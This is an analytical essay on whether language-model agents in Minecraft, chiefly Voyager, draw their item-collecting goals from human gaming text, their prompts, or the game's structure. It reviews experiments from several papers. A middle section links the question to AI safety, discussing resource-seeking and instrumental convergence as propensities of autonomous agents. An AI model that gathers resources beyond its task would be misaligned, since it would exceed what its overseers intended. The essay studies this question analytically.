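# Do Language Models Take Their Goals in Games from Human Gaming Knowledge?

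## Background: how language models set goals in games

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers turn one into an agent by wrapping it in software that describes a situation in words, carries out the model's reply as an instruction, and reports what happened. Games are convenient for this because they cost little to run and nobody gets hurt when the agent fails. Most games come with an aim, but Minecraft has no score to maximise and no story to finish. It puts the player in a large world of blocks to mine, combine and build with, and somebody has to decide what to do next.

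In some research systems, the language model chooses the goals. *Voyager* (2023), by Wang, Xie and colleagues, describes an early example, a Minecraft agent that repeatedly asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to name the agent's next task. Most of the tasks were similar: get wood, craft a pickaxe, smelt iron, put on better armour. It is hard to tell whether GPT-4 drew such goals from what human players write about the game, or from the instructions it received, or whether the game leaves a curious agent little else to do.

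### Pretraining and text about games

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. After the model makes predictions, the training program adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. This process covers trillions of tokens. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

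Language models' training data includes text about games. A model can learn from a wiki page on mining that iron ore requires a stone pickaxe. It can also learn what players usually pursue, and in what order, from a forum thread in which a player who has just found iron asks what to do next. Game-progression knowledge covers which items a game contains, how players make them, and which ones they usually seek next.

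*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web pages by topic, using a small classifier that imitates a larger model's labels. Games made up 3.0 percent, or about six billion tokens, roughly the same as crime and law. The category includes board games and gambling, so the share for video games is smaller. Developers tend to filter web text for quality before they train on it. A common filter that scores pages for educational value cut games to 0.6 percent, while another that favours text resembling conversations with GPT-4 raised them to 4.7 percent. Two developers who started from the same web crawl could therefore end up with shares of game text that differ roughly eightfold.

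Minecraft has an unusually large written record. For *MineDojo*, a research platform built on the game, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, with 33 years of footage and 2.2 billion words of English transcript. For comparison, they cite a large collection of how-to videos on general human activities that has 15 years of footage. They also collected 6,735 pages of the Minecraft wiki, including detailed recipes for every object a player can craft, and more than 340,000 posts and 6.6 million comments from the game's Reddit forum.

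These figures measure what players had put online by 2022. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training data when it released the model, so the figures can't show how much of this material the data included. Still, a model trained on the open web would very likely have seen material about Minecraft. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, already handled the game's vocabulary well enough for Fan and colleagues to use it to draft new Minecraft tasks.

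### Tech trees and acquisitive goals

A tech tree is the order in which a game's items unlock one another. Minecraft's best-known one runs through wood, stone, iron and diamond. The player first breaks a tree into logs by hand, then turns the logs into planks and some of the planks into sticks. Three planks and two sticks make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone. The player uses stone to make a better pickaxe, which can mine iron ore, and a furnace, which smelts the ore into iron. Only an iron pickaxe or a stronger one can mine diamond.

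The rules fix this order, but they do not require players to advance through it. A player can instead spend a year building a cottage from dirt and oak.

An acquisitive goal is to obtain, craft or upgrade items or resources, rather than to visit, build, help or observe. MineDojo's task list includes both kinds. The acquisitive tasks include "Obtain 1 diamond" and finding the material for a gold pickaxe and crafting it. The others include building a haunted house with a zombie inside, racing on a pig, finding an ocean and surviving for a set number of days.

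Some goals are hard to classify as acquisitive or not. Shearing a sheep counts because it yields wool, but killing a zombie counts only if the point is to get what it drops. Two people might well classify an automated mining machine differently, since it is a building project whose whole purpose is to collect things. If a player gathers forty logs to build a house, the stated goal, "collect forty logs", is acquisitive even though the player cares about the house. Counts of acquisitive goals therefore measure how often an agent set out to get something, and are less informative about what it wanted the thing for.

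MineDojo's task list also gives evidence of what a model could have learned from players. It contains 1,581 survival, harvesting, tech tree and combat tasks whose success a program can check from the state of the game. Another 1,560 are "creative" tasks with no such check. Fan and colleagues took 1,042 of those from YouTube tutorials, including one to grow a cactus up to the sky. Players evidently publish plenty besides advice on getting better tools. If GPT-4 took its goals from them, we would still need to explain why it adopted goals such as making pickaxes and not creative ones such as growing the cactus.

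### How Voyager works

Voyager uses GPT-4 without further training. The agent stores what it learns outside the model, in lists of past tasks and a collection of programs. Software describes the game to the model in words, without showing it the screen, and moves the character through a JavaScript library called Mineflayer.

Each Voyager cycle starts with a prompt asking GPT-4 for a task. The prompt can list what the character carries and wears, nearby blocks and creatures, the type of terrain, the time of day, health, hunger and position. It also includes the tasks the agent has completed or failed and an instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible. Once the agent has some experience, a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, adds questions and answers about the game. GPT-4 writes brief reasoning and then names a single task, such as crafting a stone shovel. Wang and colleagues call this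 component the automatic curriculum. In ordinary runs, it is the only part of Voyager that sets the agent's goals.

GPT-4 next receives the task in a different prompt, along with the five stored programs that look most relevant, and writes a program to carry it out. The software runs the new program in the game and collects the results. If the character has too few sticks, for example, the results include a message that the shovel needs two more. The software adds this message and any error from the JavaScript interpreter to the prompt for the next attempt.

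A separate call to GPT-4 acts as a critic. Given the task and the character's current state, it judges whether the task succeeded and, if not, suggests what to change. The critic sometimes failed to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

The agent has four attempts at a task. If the critic passes an attempt, the program enters the skill library, indexed by a short description of what it does, and the task joins the completed list. If all four fail, the task joins the failed list, and the curriculum may propose it again later. In either case, the agent then gets a new task. New programs can build on old ones, so the agent does not have to work out how to chop wood every time it needs a handle.

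Voyager obtained 63 distinct items within 160 prompting iterations, 3.3 times as many as the agents Wang and colleagues compared it with. Those agents were ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, which are general methods for getting language models to act. The researchers had to adapt them because none worked in Minecraft without changes. The table gives the average number of iterations each agent needed to reach each level of the tech tree, and how many of its three runs reached that level.

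| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 (3 of 3) | 11 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 (3 of 3) | 9 (3 of 3) | 29 (3 of 3) | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 (3 of 3) | 94 (3 of 3) | 135 (3 of 3) | never |
| ReAct | never | never | never | never |
| Reflexion | never | never | never | never |

There were only three runs, and the diamond result comes from just one of them. The results are also dated, since they come from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The picture that has lasted is of a language model that chooses its own goals and advances up the tech tree. The main score calls for some caution here because it counted distinct items, so an agent that spent its 160 iterations building a stone bridge would have scored poorly.

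In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen agents on a small simulated island for thirty hours each without an assigned task. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, stacked towers, climbed hills, laid out patterns on the ground and staged versions of bowling and basketball. Language models left to themselves therefore don't always set about collecting. We can learn little else from the comparison with Voyager, because everything that might explain Voyager's goals had changed at once. The island was unfamiliar and offered twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, with no series of better tools to work towards. The instructions were also different, and the model was three years newer.

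### Three answers

There are three possible explanations for why GPT-4 proposes getting iron tools in Minecraft. The first is that it is recalling what it learned from the writing of players who went for iron tools. The second is that the prompt steers it towards certain goals, and the interface makes some goals easier to state and check than others. The third is that Minecraft is item-gated, meaning that most new experiences become possible only after the player has certain items, so any agent that seeks novelty there will accumulate items, regardless of what it has read.

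All of these explanations could be true together. A model might use remembered recipes to satisfy a prompt that asks for novelty, in a game where most new things are items. Separating the explanations requires changing one factor while holding the others fixed. If the game's recipes change, for example, a model that recites the usual order of progress should keep proposing the usual items, while a model that responds to the current game should start proposing whatever now makes further progress possible.

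### Knowing how and wanting

Knowing how to obtain an item is different from choosing to pursue it. A person can know how to get a mortgage without wanting one. Researchers studying artificial agents can easily overlook this difference because they tend to measure both by how many items the agent obtains.

Formal accounts of agents separate an agent's goal from its model of the world. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of methods for training systems that make decisions in sequence, describes an agent with an internal state *z*, a goal *g* and a policy π, the rule that selects the next action, π(*z*, *g*). The agent may also have a world model, a separate component that predicts the results of its actions. Two agents with the same world model but different goals will act differently.

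A language model has no separate parts for goals and knowledge. The same weights produce the proposal to craft an iron pickaxe and the recipe for crafting it, and pretraining shaped both. This report therefore uses "wanting" as shorthand for the goals a model names when it has a choice, with no claim about what, if anything, goes on inside the model. These goals can go beyond what the model knows about the game. Voyager's curriculum occasionally included crafting a copper sword or chestplate, neither of which existed in the game at the time.

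Voyager's experiments show how easily choosing a goal gets confused with the ability to achieve it. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues emptied the character's inventory, moved it to a new world and assigned it four tasks: obtaining a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Voyager completed each task in all three attempts. Because the researchers chose the tasks, the experiment tested only Voyager's ability to complete them.

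The count of 63 items is more ambiguous because it depends on both the goals GPT-4 proposed and its skill in reaching them. Wang and colleagues found that the agent obtained 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when the weaker GPT-3.5 did. That gap reflects programming ability rather than a difference in goals. The same problem affects any study that gives an agent a wiki or a recipe list and finds that it crafts more. The agent may have become better at crafting or its goals may have changed, and the item count alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

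Experiments that isolate the choice of goal are fairly rare. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) criticize most tests of language models, and most studies of people, for imposing a goal and measuring performance on it. They instead used an alchemy game in which the player chose one of six potions on each turn and then tried to guess its ingredients in the right order. Some potions took two ingredients and others four, so the player could see in advance which were harder. After a short practice stage, the player had 144 turns of free choice, followed by a surprise test on every potion.

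That last test measures what players knew separately from what they chose. Someone who found one recipe and brewed it repeatedly would have a nearly perfect record during play but fail the test. Molinaro and colleagues compared 175 people with 50 runs each of five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either settled on a single solution and exploited it or performed surprisingly badly, with little variation between runs of the same model. The habit of settling on one solution would not have appeared if the researchers had assigned the potions.

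A simpler method is to ask for goals without having anyone carry them out. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) compared tasks that people came up with against tasks from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. The model's tasks were less social, less physical and more abstract, though raters found them more fun and more novel. This method keeps skill from affecting which goals are recorded, but it misses how goals change over hours of play, when each success changes what an agent can sensibly try next. GPT-4o's preference for abstract tasks also differs from GPT-4's pursuit of iron ore in Minecraft, which is a reason to doubt that GPT-4's goals there reflect a general preference that language models carry from one setting to another.

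### Why the source of the goals matters

Molinaro and colleagues argue that the critical safety concerns about AI typically arise from propensities, meaning what a system does when it has full autonomy, but that research has concentrated on capabilities. They cite Tessa, a wellness chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States had to suspend after it began suggesting weight-loss goals to people with eating disorders. Tessa may have been quite good at weight-loss advice, but the problem was that it gave such advice to those users at all.

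Resource-seeking is one of the propensities that people in AI safety discuss most. According to the instrumental convergence argument, almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources, so capable agents with very different aims will tend to gather them without being told to. Agents that accumulate resources in games seem to demonstrate this on a small scale. Voyager, for example, chose its own tasks and ended up with iron tools and a full inventory.

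The strength of this evidence depends on where the goals came from. If GPT-4 was repeating the habits of Minecraft players, Voyager is mainly evidence about those players, and only weak evidence that resource-seeking arises by itself. If the prompt steered the model towards collecting, the evidence is weaker still, because the behaviour was requested. The explanation closest to the original argument is that the structure of the world led the model to collect items. An agent that accumulates items only because they open up further possibilities is doing roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, at least in worlds built like Minecraft.

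Imitated goals could still be harmful, because an agent that hoards in imitation of people is still hoarding. Models also read about human acquisition outside games. In the web pages that Wettig and colleagues sorted, finance and business made up 7.5 percent, two and a half times the share of games. The remedy, however, depends on why the model hoards. If it is imitating people, a developer can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon or, with much more effort, change what the model learns from. Neither would do much if the model accumulates resources because the world rewards accumulation.

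Molinaro and colleagues note that researchers now build language models into systems for automated science and self-directed learning, where the model picks which problems are new and interesting enough to pursue. The hope is that the model has absorbed a human sense of what is interesting. If it has only learned the order of steps in common game walkthroughs, it may have much less to offer in fields that have no such guide.

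## The case that models recall their goals from human gaming knowledge

Suppose an agent's software prompts a language model for the next task of a Minecraft character carrying three logs. Players who write about this situation tend to recommend making planks and a crafting table, so a model trained on their advice will probably suggest the same. On this view, the model's goals come from the advice players give each other.

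### What the agents' designers expected

Wang and colleagues write that Voyager's automatic curriculum, the component that proposes tasks, uses "the internet-scale knowledge contained within GPT-4". They compare a good agent to a human player, who typically starts by mining wood and cooking food and later fights monsters and crafts diamond tools. They say the agent should likewise choose tasks that suit its skills and surroundings, so in a desert it should learn to harvest sand and cactus before iron. Voyager's software could also fetch pages from the Minecraft wiki for GPT-3.5, the cheaper model that supplied background on the game. They considered the wiki optional because they thought GPT-3.5 already understood the game's mechanics well.

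Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) made a more explicit prediction in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*. An agent that learns by trial and error and is rewarded for anything new can waste its time on trivial novelty, such as the movement of leaves on a tree. They predicted that a language model's knowledge of the world would produce better goals that were diverse, meaningful to people and feasible in the agent's current situation. For example, a model trained on human writing should suggest chopping a tree rather than drinking one.

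Du and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, using a method called ELLM (Exploring with LLMs). At each step, software describes the scene in words, lists the verbs available to the agent and asks Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, what to do. The software then rewards the agent if a description of what it did is similar enough to one of Codex's suggestions. Du and colleagues had expanded the game's actions to include nonsensical ones, such as eating a zombie, so a goal-setter without common sense could suggest many nonsensical goals.

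Of the goals Codex suggested, 64.9 percent were sensible, suited to the situation and achievable. Another 16.4 percent violated common sense, and 13.6 percent did not fit the agent's circumstances. The remaining 5 percent were impossible in Crafter, though most were reasonable ideas, such as building a house. Agents trained on Codex's goals unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode. Agents that sought only novelty unlocked fewer than three, while an agent rewarded from a list of the valid goals unlocked about nine.

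Codex therefore contributed something that the search for novelty lacked, but it is less clear that this was gaming knowledge. Someone who has never played a video game also knows that people don't drink trees, and much of Codex's advantage could have come from such common sense.

### Learning what people find interesting

A model might also have learned from people which goals are worth pursuing. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that models already have human concepts of interestingness because people write about what interests or bores them. Researchers have tried to define interestingness with formulas, but agents tend to find ways to score well without doing anything interesting. The paper proposes asking a language model what is interesting instead.

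They also used Crafter, where they mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent could not complete. In the main experiment, the boring tasks were repeats, such as collecting a set number of logs, from two to ten. One group of agents practised tasks at random, and another practised those on which its success rate was changing fastest. A third group used the same measure of progress, but GPT-3 judged which tasks were interesting and the software cut the weight of the boring ones to a thousandth. The random group typically learned 3 of the 15 interesting tasks, the progress group 9, and the group with GPT-3's judgments 14.

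This is good evidence that GPT-3 could distinguish a new kind of task from a repeat, but poor evidence that it judged acquisitive goals especially interesting. Zhang and colleagues had already removed the survival part of the game to focus on gathering and crafting, so GPT-3 never had to choose between acquisitive goals and other kinds. Its prompt also included examples of how to pick interesting tasks. Still, the result suggests what form acquisition might take. A model that judged tasks this way would try to get the next tool rather than keep collecting logs, which is roughly how Voyager behaved.

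In a second experiment, GPT-4 invented tasks for a simulated robot in a kitchen. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the robot could already find an apple, a knife and a potato, and GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and locating the coffee machine. The prompt asked for as many interestingly different tasks as possible, but only picking up the knife involves obtaining anything. This fits the view that models recall their goals, since people mostly write about kitchens as places to prepare food. It also fits the other explanations about equally well, because the kitchen had no series of better knives to work towards and the prompt described what the robot could do and which objects it might find.

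The follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), adds a second model that compares each task the first model proposes with the most similar earlier tasks and decides whether it is interesting enough to keep. The reasoning is that models are often better at evaluating an idea than at producing one. If the models' sense of what is interesting comes from human writing, then human writing affects both which tasks are proposed and which are kept.

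Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compared a language model's judgments of interest with people's in mathematics rather than games. The model rated theorems from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs, for how significant mathematicians would find them. In pairs of theorems from the same subfield, where the library's contributors had listed only one as a main result, the model ranked the listed theorem higher about 76 percent of the time. A simple statistical model using measurable features, such as proof length, did as well, even when the language model could see the proofs. The language model did better only on curated lists of theorems. Gangloff attributes this to its knowledge of the canon, meaning the results that mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks.

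The diamond pickaxe is arguably part of Minecraft's canon. If models judge goals in games as they judge theorems, its reputation alone could make it attractive. In an obscure game, a model would have less information about which goals are well regarded. This is only an analogy, however, because rating a finished theorem is quite different from deciding what to do next.

### What Codex knew about Minecraft's items

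If models take their goals from what people have written about games, they should know most about the parts of a game that they tend to pursue. Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, measured what Codex knew about 391 Minecraft items. They were building DECKARD, an agent that starts with a language model's guess at all the game's recipes and corrects it through play. To get this guess, they gave Codex the beginning of a Python dictionary and had it write an entry for each item, listing the ingredients, quantities and any equipment the player needs.

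Thirty-seven of the items belong to the tool tech tree. They are 25 tools, along with the materials and equipment for making them. The table shows how often Codex was right.

| What Codex had to predict | All 391 items | 37 tool-tree items |
|---|---|---|
| Whether players collect the item or craft it | 57% | 100% |
| Whether it requires a crafting table or furnace | 84% | 96% |
| The ingredients | 66% | 81% |
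| The ingredients and their quantities | 55% | 69% |

The gap is largest on the easiest question, which is whether players collect or craft an item. Codex answered correctly for every item in the tool tree. For the other 354 items, the percentages imply that it was right only slightly more than half the time, about as often as a coin toss would be. Codex also added false requirements to 42 percent of all items, but to only 8 percent of those in the tool tree.

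Nottingham and colleagues suggest that Codex did better on the tool tree because its items are more common and more relevant to agents that craft. This fits the idea that people write more about pickaxes than about brown mushroom blocks. This explanation is an inference, since nobody counted how often each item appeared in Codex's training data.

Tools are also easier to learn because their recipes follow a pattern. The 25 tools are five types (hoe, sword, axe, pickaxe and shovel), each in five materials. Every pickaxe takes two sticks and three pieces of its material, so a model that learns this rule has five recipes. The prompt also helped, because its two worked examples, the diamond and the diamond pickaxe, both came from the tool tree and gave Codex one of the pickaxe recipes. These advantages could explain some of the 14-point lead on exact recipes. They are a less convincing explanation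 for the perfect score on collecting versus crafting, which also covered coal, furnaces and gold ore.

The experiment measured what Codex knew but didn't let it choose goals. The researchers supplied the list of items, and DECKARD's software allows only items as subgoals. When the target was a stone pickaxe, DECKARD learned to craft it in 2.6 million steps of play with Codex's knowledge, compared with 32 million without it. We can't tell from this whether Codex would have chosen that goal itself.

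### What Voyager collected, and in what order

Voyager's runs are more useful here because GPT-4 chose the tasks. Wang and colleagues list everything the agent obtained in each of its three main runs. Some items varied with the terrain. The agent collected cactus and bamboo in the run through a desert and a bamboo jungle, a snowball in the run across snowy plains, and kelp in a run that reached the ocean. But every run also produced an iron pickaxe, an iron sword, a shield and a full suit of iron armour, much the same kit that an experienced player would recommend to a beginner.

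The armour modestly supports recall. A Minecraft character who dies normally drops everything it is carrying, which gives players a good reason to protect themselves. Wang and colleagues had changed this so that Voyager's character came back with its inventory intact. The curriculum's prompt contained nothing about the change, so GPT-4 would have been relying on what it knew about the ordinary game. The support is only modest because each piece of armour was also a new item to discover, and the prompt included an instruction to look for better equipment.

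Wang and colleagues also tested the curriculum by replacing it with a random one, and the agent discovered 93 percent fewer items. GPT-4's choice of goals was valuable in that sense, but the random curriculum picked each task from a list of 101 items that Voyager had previously obtained, so all of its goals were to acquire items too.

A third version used ten tasks that the researchers had written. The first was to mine three logs, the last was to mine a diamond, and the rest were to mine, craft or smelt something. The agent also found fewer items with this curriculum than with GPT-4's. Wang and colleagues point out that a fixed list can't adapt to the agent's situation. This list was also meant to lead to a diamond, so it was poorly suited to a test that counted different kinds of item.

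In all three curricula, the agent was therefore assigned things to get. The experiment varied which things and in what order, so it gives no evidence about why GPT-4 favoured goals of this kind over others. Wang and colleagues explain the 93 percent drop by saying that some tasks are too hard when the agent attempts them out of order. An agent with no tools, for example, will fail if its first task is to get a diamond sword.

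GPT-4 may have known a workable order for the tasks from its training, in which case knowledge of how the game progresses did contribute. But GPT-4 also had information that the random curriculum did not use, including the character's inventory and the tasks it had already failed. A person who had never heard of Minecraft could use that information to avoid some bad choices. To test whether GPT-4's preference for items mattered, researchers would need a curriculum that includes tasks such as finding an ocean or building a bridge, and a score that credits them.

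### Mistaken goals as evidence of origin

A sensible goal, such as making an iron pickaxe, fits all three explanations. Mistakes can be more informative, just as two students who give the same strange wrong answer are more likely to have copied than two who both answer correctly. If a model pursues something that isn't in the current game, it can't have gotten the idea from that game.

GPT-4 proposed a copper sword and a copper chestplate for Voyager, but neither existed in Minecraft at the time. Mojang, the game's developer, added copper tools and armour in 2025, so a newer model that proposes a copper sword may be right.

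GPT-4 could have read about copper swords in other games, or in unofficial modifications of Minecraft. It could also have come up with the idea itself. The agent obtained copper ingots in all three runs, and Minecraft players can turn iron and gold ingots into swords and chestplates, so it is natural to assume that copper works the same way. Mojang later added copper swords and chestplates to the game.

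Another of GPT-4's mistakes makes this explanation more plausible. While writing a program for the agent, GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe". Minecraft has acacia wood and planks, but an axe made from acacia planks is just a wooden axe. GPT-4 corrected the program after the software reported that no such item existed. GPT-4 probably combined a material with a tool rather than remembering a passage about acacia axes, and it could have produced the copper sword in the same way.

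This weakens the claim that GPT-4 remembered a particular item, but it probably still learned in pretraining that players make swords from ingots, since the curriculum's prompt doesn't explain this. That knowledge didn't necessarily come from games, because people have also made real weapons from copper. The mistake suggests that GPT-4 was using general knowledge to fill gaps in what it knew about Minecraft.

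An item with an arbitrary name would be much stronger evidence than a copper sword, which is easy to predict. Suppose one edition of a game requires a particular character's lost umbrella to open a gate, while another edition has no umbrella. A model that spent hours looking for the umbrella in the second edition could hardly have invented it by combining familiar materials and tools.

Even a perfect example of this kind would show only where the model got the idea of the umbrella and that it was pursuing a step it had read about. We couldn't conclude that the model generally prefers collecting to other activities, because a model can also misremember a place to visit or a person to help. To learn about that preference, researchers would have to record mistaken goals of all kinds and count how many involved collecting something. Wang and colleagues report only that GPT-4 occasionally made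 such mistakes.

The goals a model fails to propose are also evidence. Du and colleagues report that Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe in Crafter, and their agents typically didn't learn to make wood swords either. This fits poorly with the recall explanation, because Crafter imitates Minecraft, where a wooden pickaxe is one of the first things a player makes. A model that automatically repeated Minecraft's usual order of progress should have suggested one almost immediately.

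Du and colleagues attribute such errors to missing knowledge of the specific game. Yet Codex showed a good deal of knowledge about Minecraft's tools when Nottingham and colleagues asked about the game by name, though the comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different versions of Codex. The model may draw on knowledge of game progression only when something in the prompt indicates a particular game. Du and colleagues gave Codex a list of verbs, a description of the scene and two sample answers to guide its format, which may not have been enough. Voyager's prompt, by contrast, named Minecraft in its first sentence.

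### Imitating players without a prompt

Voyager had instructions to seek novelty, which could have caused some of its collecting. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had no instructions. It learned by imitating videos of people playing Minecraft. Before any further training, it had no reward for completing tasks either.

Online videos don't record which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore paid people to play while software recorded their keyboard and mouse, and used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a model that infers the player's actions from the video. That model labelled about 70,000 hours of video from the internet. A second model then learned to predict what a player would do next from what had been on the screen so far. It played the game by taking the actions it predicted.

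The researchers ran this agent more than 2,500 times, for an hour each time. It chopped down trees, turned logs into planks and sometimes made sticks or a crafting table. It also gathered flowers and made dyes from them, ate berries and mushrooms, hunted animals, and took rare items from chests in villages. Some of its other behaviour had little to do with collecting. It swam, fought zombies, and climbed by repeatedly jumping and placing a block under its feet.

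The agent was not very good at crafting. It averaged 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the paid players averaged 5.44, and it got no further up the tech tree. But it collected a wide range of things without being asked, so an agent can pick up acquisitive behaviour from people without being prompted to seek novelty.

How much the agent collected depended partly on which players it imitated. Baker and colleagues searched for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and kept only footage of survival mode, in which players start with nothing and have to gather or craft what they need. This excluded other kinds of play, including building without gathering materials first. An agent that learned from a broader selection might have spent more time building.

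The choice of videos also makes it harder to separate human habits from the structure of the game. Players in survival mode gather wood because they can't do much without it. An agent that imitates them, or a language model that learns from their advice, acquires a habit that the game encouraged in people. Even if we could show that GPT-4 learned all its goals from players, we would still need to explain the players' goals, and Minecraft's rules would probably be a large part of the explanation.

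Baker and colleagues varied the human examples while keeping the game the same. They trained the agent further on one of two smaller collections. The first contained videos of people starting a new world. After training on it, the agent made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as before but showed no new behaviour. The second came from paid players who had ten minutes to build a basic house. When trained on this collection instead, the agent made 213 times as many crafting tables as before and began to craft wooden and stone tools.

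This is some of the best evidence that human examples affect what an agent acquires, since there was still no prompt and the rules of the game hadn't changed. Some of the increase must have come from greater skill, because the original agent was clumsy and the new examples showed it how to craft. The examples with the larger effect came from people assigned to build a house, who made tools along the way. The agent learned to make tools too, so its behaviour looked more acquisitive even though the people it copied were trying to build.

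## The case that the prompt and interface dictate the goals

Baker and colleagues' imitation agent gathered things although nobody had told it to. But GPT-4 received instructions every time it chose a task for Voyager, many of them about getting items. If those instructions explain its choices, the iron pickaxes and suits of armour mostly reflect what Voyager's designers wanted, and GPT-4 might have chosen quite different goals under a different prompt.

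### The wording of Voyager's prompt

Wang and colleagues publish the full prompt for the automatic curriculum, which they wrote in the first person, as though a player were asking GPT-4 for advice. It opens with the player's overall aim, then lists the information about the game that will follow, sometimes with hints about how to use it. It then gives eight numbered criteria and a sample answer. The table sorts the passages related to the choice of goal.

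| Passage in the prompt | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Aim: discover and accomplish as many diverse things as possible | Novelty |
| Aim: become the world's best Minecraft player | Depends on what the model has learned about good players |
| Hint: put on any better armour the player is carrying | Acquisition |
| Hint: move items in and out of chests, and look inside unopened ones | Both |
| Criterion 2: be specific about what to collect, craft or kill | Acquisition |
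| Criterion 3: use a short format such as mine, craft, smelt, kill, cook or equip | Mostly acquisition |
| Criterion 4: avoid tasks too hard for the player's resources and skills | Neither |
| Criterion 5: choose novel and interesting tasks, look for rare resources, upgrade tools and equipment | Both |
| Criterion 6: repeat tasks only when necessary, for example to gather resources for a harder one | Both |
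| Criterion 7: explore, and don't build or dig a shelter even at night | Novelty |
| Criterion 8: avoid tasks that the player's status can't verify, including all placing, building, planting and trading | Acquisition, by excluding many alternatives |
| Sample answer: the inventory is empty, so get a wood log | Acquisition |

Wang and colleagues describe the curriculum as a form of novelty search, a family of methods that reward an agent for doing something new rather than for approaching a fixed target. The opening aim fits that description. But in criterion 5, where the prompt describes novel and interesting tasks, the only concrete examples are rare resources and better materials. A person reading this would reasonably conclude that the new things worth discovering are mostly items.

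The aim of becoming the best player is vaguer, since players admire people who build cathedrals as well as people with diamond armour. GPT-4 had to interpret the phrase using the rest of the prompt or text about players in its training data.

Four of the six task formats (mine, craft, smelt and cook) produce an item, and equipping uses one. Killing can serve either kind of goal. No format covers visiting, watching or helping. The list ends in "etc.", so GPT-4 could use other verbs, and apparently it did. Wang and colleagues print five programs from Voyager's skill library, including one that fills a bucket with water and one that catches five fish. Neither verb was on the list, but both tasks put something in the inventory.

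The prompt bans shelters, even though Minecraft players routinely advise beginners to build one before dark, when monsters come out. Designers rarely forbid something that never comes up, so GPT-4 may have proposed shelters while Wang and colleagues were developing the prompt, though they don't report this. If so, the model's recall of players' habits included at least one common goal other than acquiring things, and the designers removed it.

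Criterion 8 excludes much more. It bans trading, which is a way of getting items, but it also bans building and planting, which are a large part of what people do in Minecraft when they aren't collecting.

The temperature setting, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each token, also left little room for unusual goals. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.1 for the curriculum, to encourage some variety, and to zero for everything else. A temperature of 0.1 raises the odds between two candidate tokens to the tenth power, so odds of 3 to 2 become about 58 to 1. Even if the prompt made GPT-4 only slightly more likely to propose items, the agent could have pursued them nearly every time.

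### What GPT-4 could see of the game

Wang and colleagues released the software's description of the game to GPT-4 in stages, according to how many tasks the agent had completed.

| Information in the prompt | Completed tasks before it appears |
|---|---|
| Core inventory, equipment, nearby blocks, position | 0 |
| Nearby creatures | 5 |
| Full inventory | 7 |
| Other blocks seen recently, type of terrain | 10 |
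| Health, hunger, time of day, questions and answers about the game | 15 |

The core inventory covers logs, planks, sticks, crafting tables, furnaces, dirt, coal, pickaxes, swords and axes. Apart from the dirt, this is roughly what a player needs to make the first tools and start smelting. If the character picked a flower on its way to the first tree, GPT-4's prompt would not include it until the agent had completed seven tasks. The prompt did include the types of block within 32 blocks of the character from the start, which gave GPT-4 some information about the surroundings.

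GPT-4 had no information about animals or villagers during the first five tasks, so it could hardly propose following a particular pig. Wang and colleagues wanted the agent to start with basic skills and progress to more complex and varied ones, but their schedule also meant that GPT-4 at first had little besides blocks and tools to set goals about.

GPT-3.5 writes the five to ten questions about the game and then answers them. Wang and colleagues gave it sample questions to follow. Some are unrelated to items, such as how to defeat a creeper, an exploding monster. Others are about how to obtain diamond ore, what a stone pickaxe does better than a wooden one, and how to use a furnace to upgrade equipment. The instructions rule out questions about building, on the grounds that it is too hard for the player. GPT-4 was therefore likely to receive much advice about tools, and none about houses,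 from the sixteenth task onwards.

### How the software judged success

The critic, which decides whether a task succeeded, relied on a written description too. For mining and smelting, its instructions were to check only the inventory. In one worked example, the critic concludes that the character killed a zombie because the character is carrying rotten flesh, which zombies drop.

Some goals cannot be checked from such a description. The critic received a list of the types of block nearby but not their arrangement, so it could not tell a tower from a heap. Wang and colleagues also did not give it information about nearby creatures, so it could not have confirmed that the character had led a pig home.

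But the software could check more than the curriculum prompt allowed. The critic received the character's position and the type of terrain, which were enough to confirm that the character had reached an ocean. Another of the critic's worked examples was planting a wheat seed, which it could verify because farmland and wheat appeared among the nearby blocks. Yet criterion 8 had ruled out all planting tasks. The limits of the interface explain the ban on building fairly well, but they don't explain the ban on planting or the lack of any format for travel.

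The critic's verdicts also influenced later goals. GPT-4 saw the list of failed tasks under the heading "Failed tasks that are too hard". A bridge that the agent had built correctly could end up on that list if the critic failed to recognise it. Even without a ban on building, GPT-4 might have come to favour goals that put something in the inventory, because those were the tasks recorded as successes.

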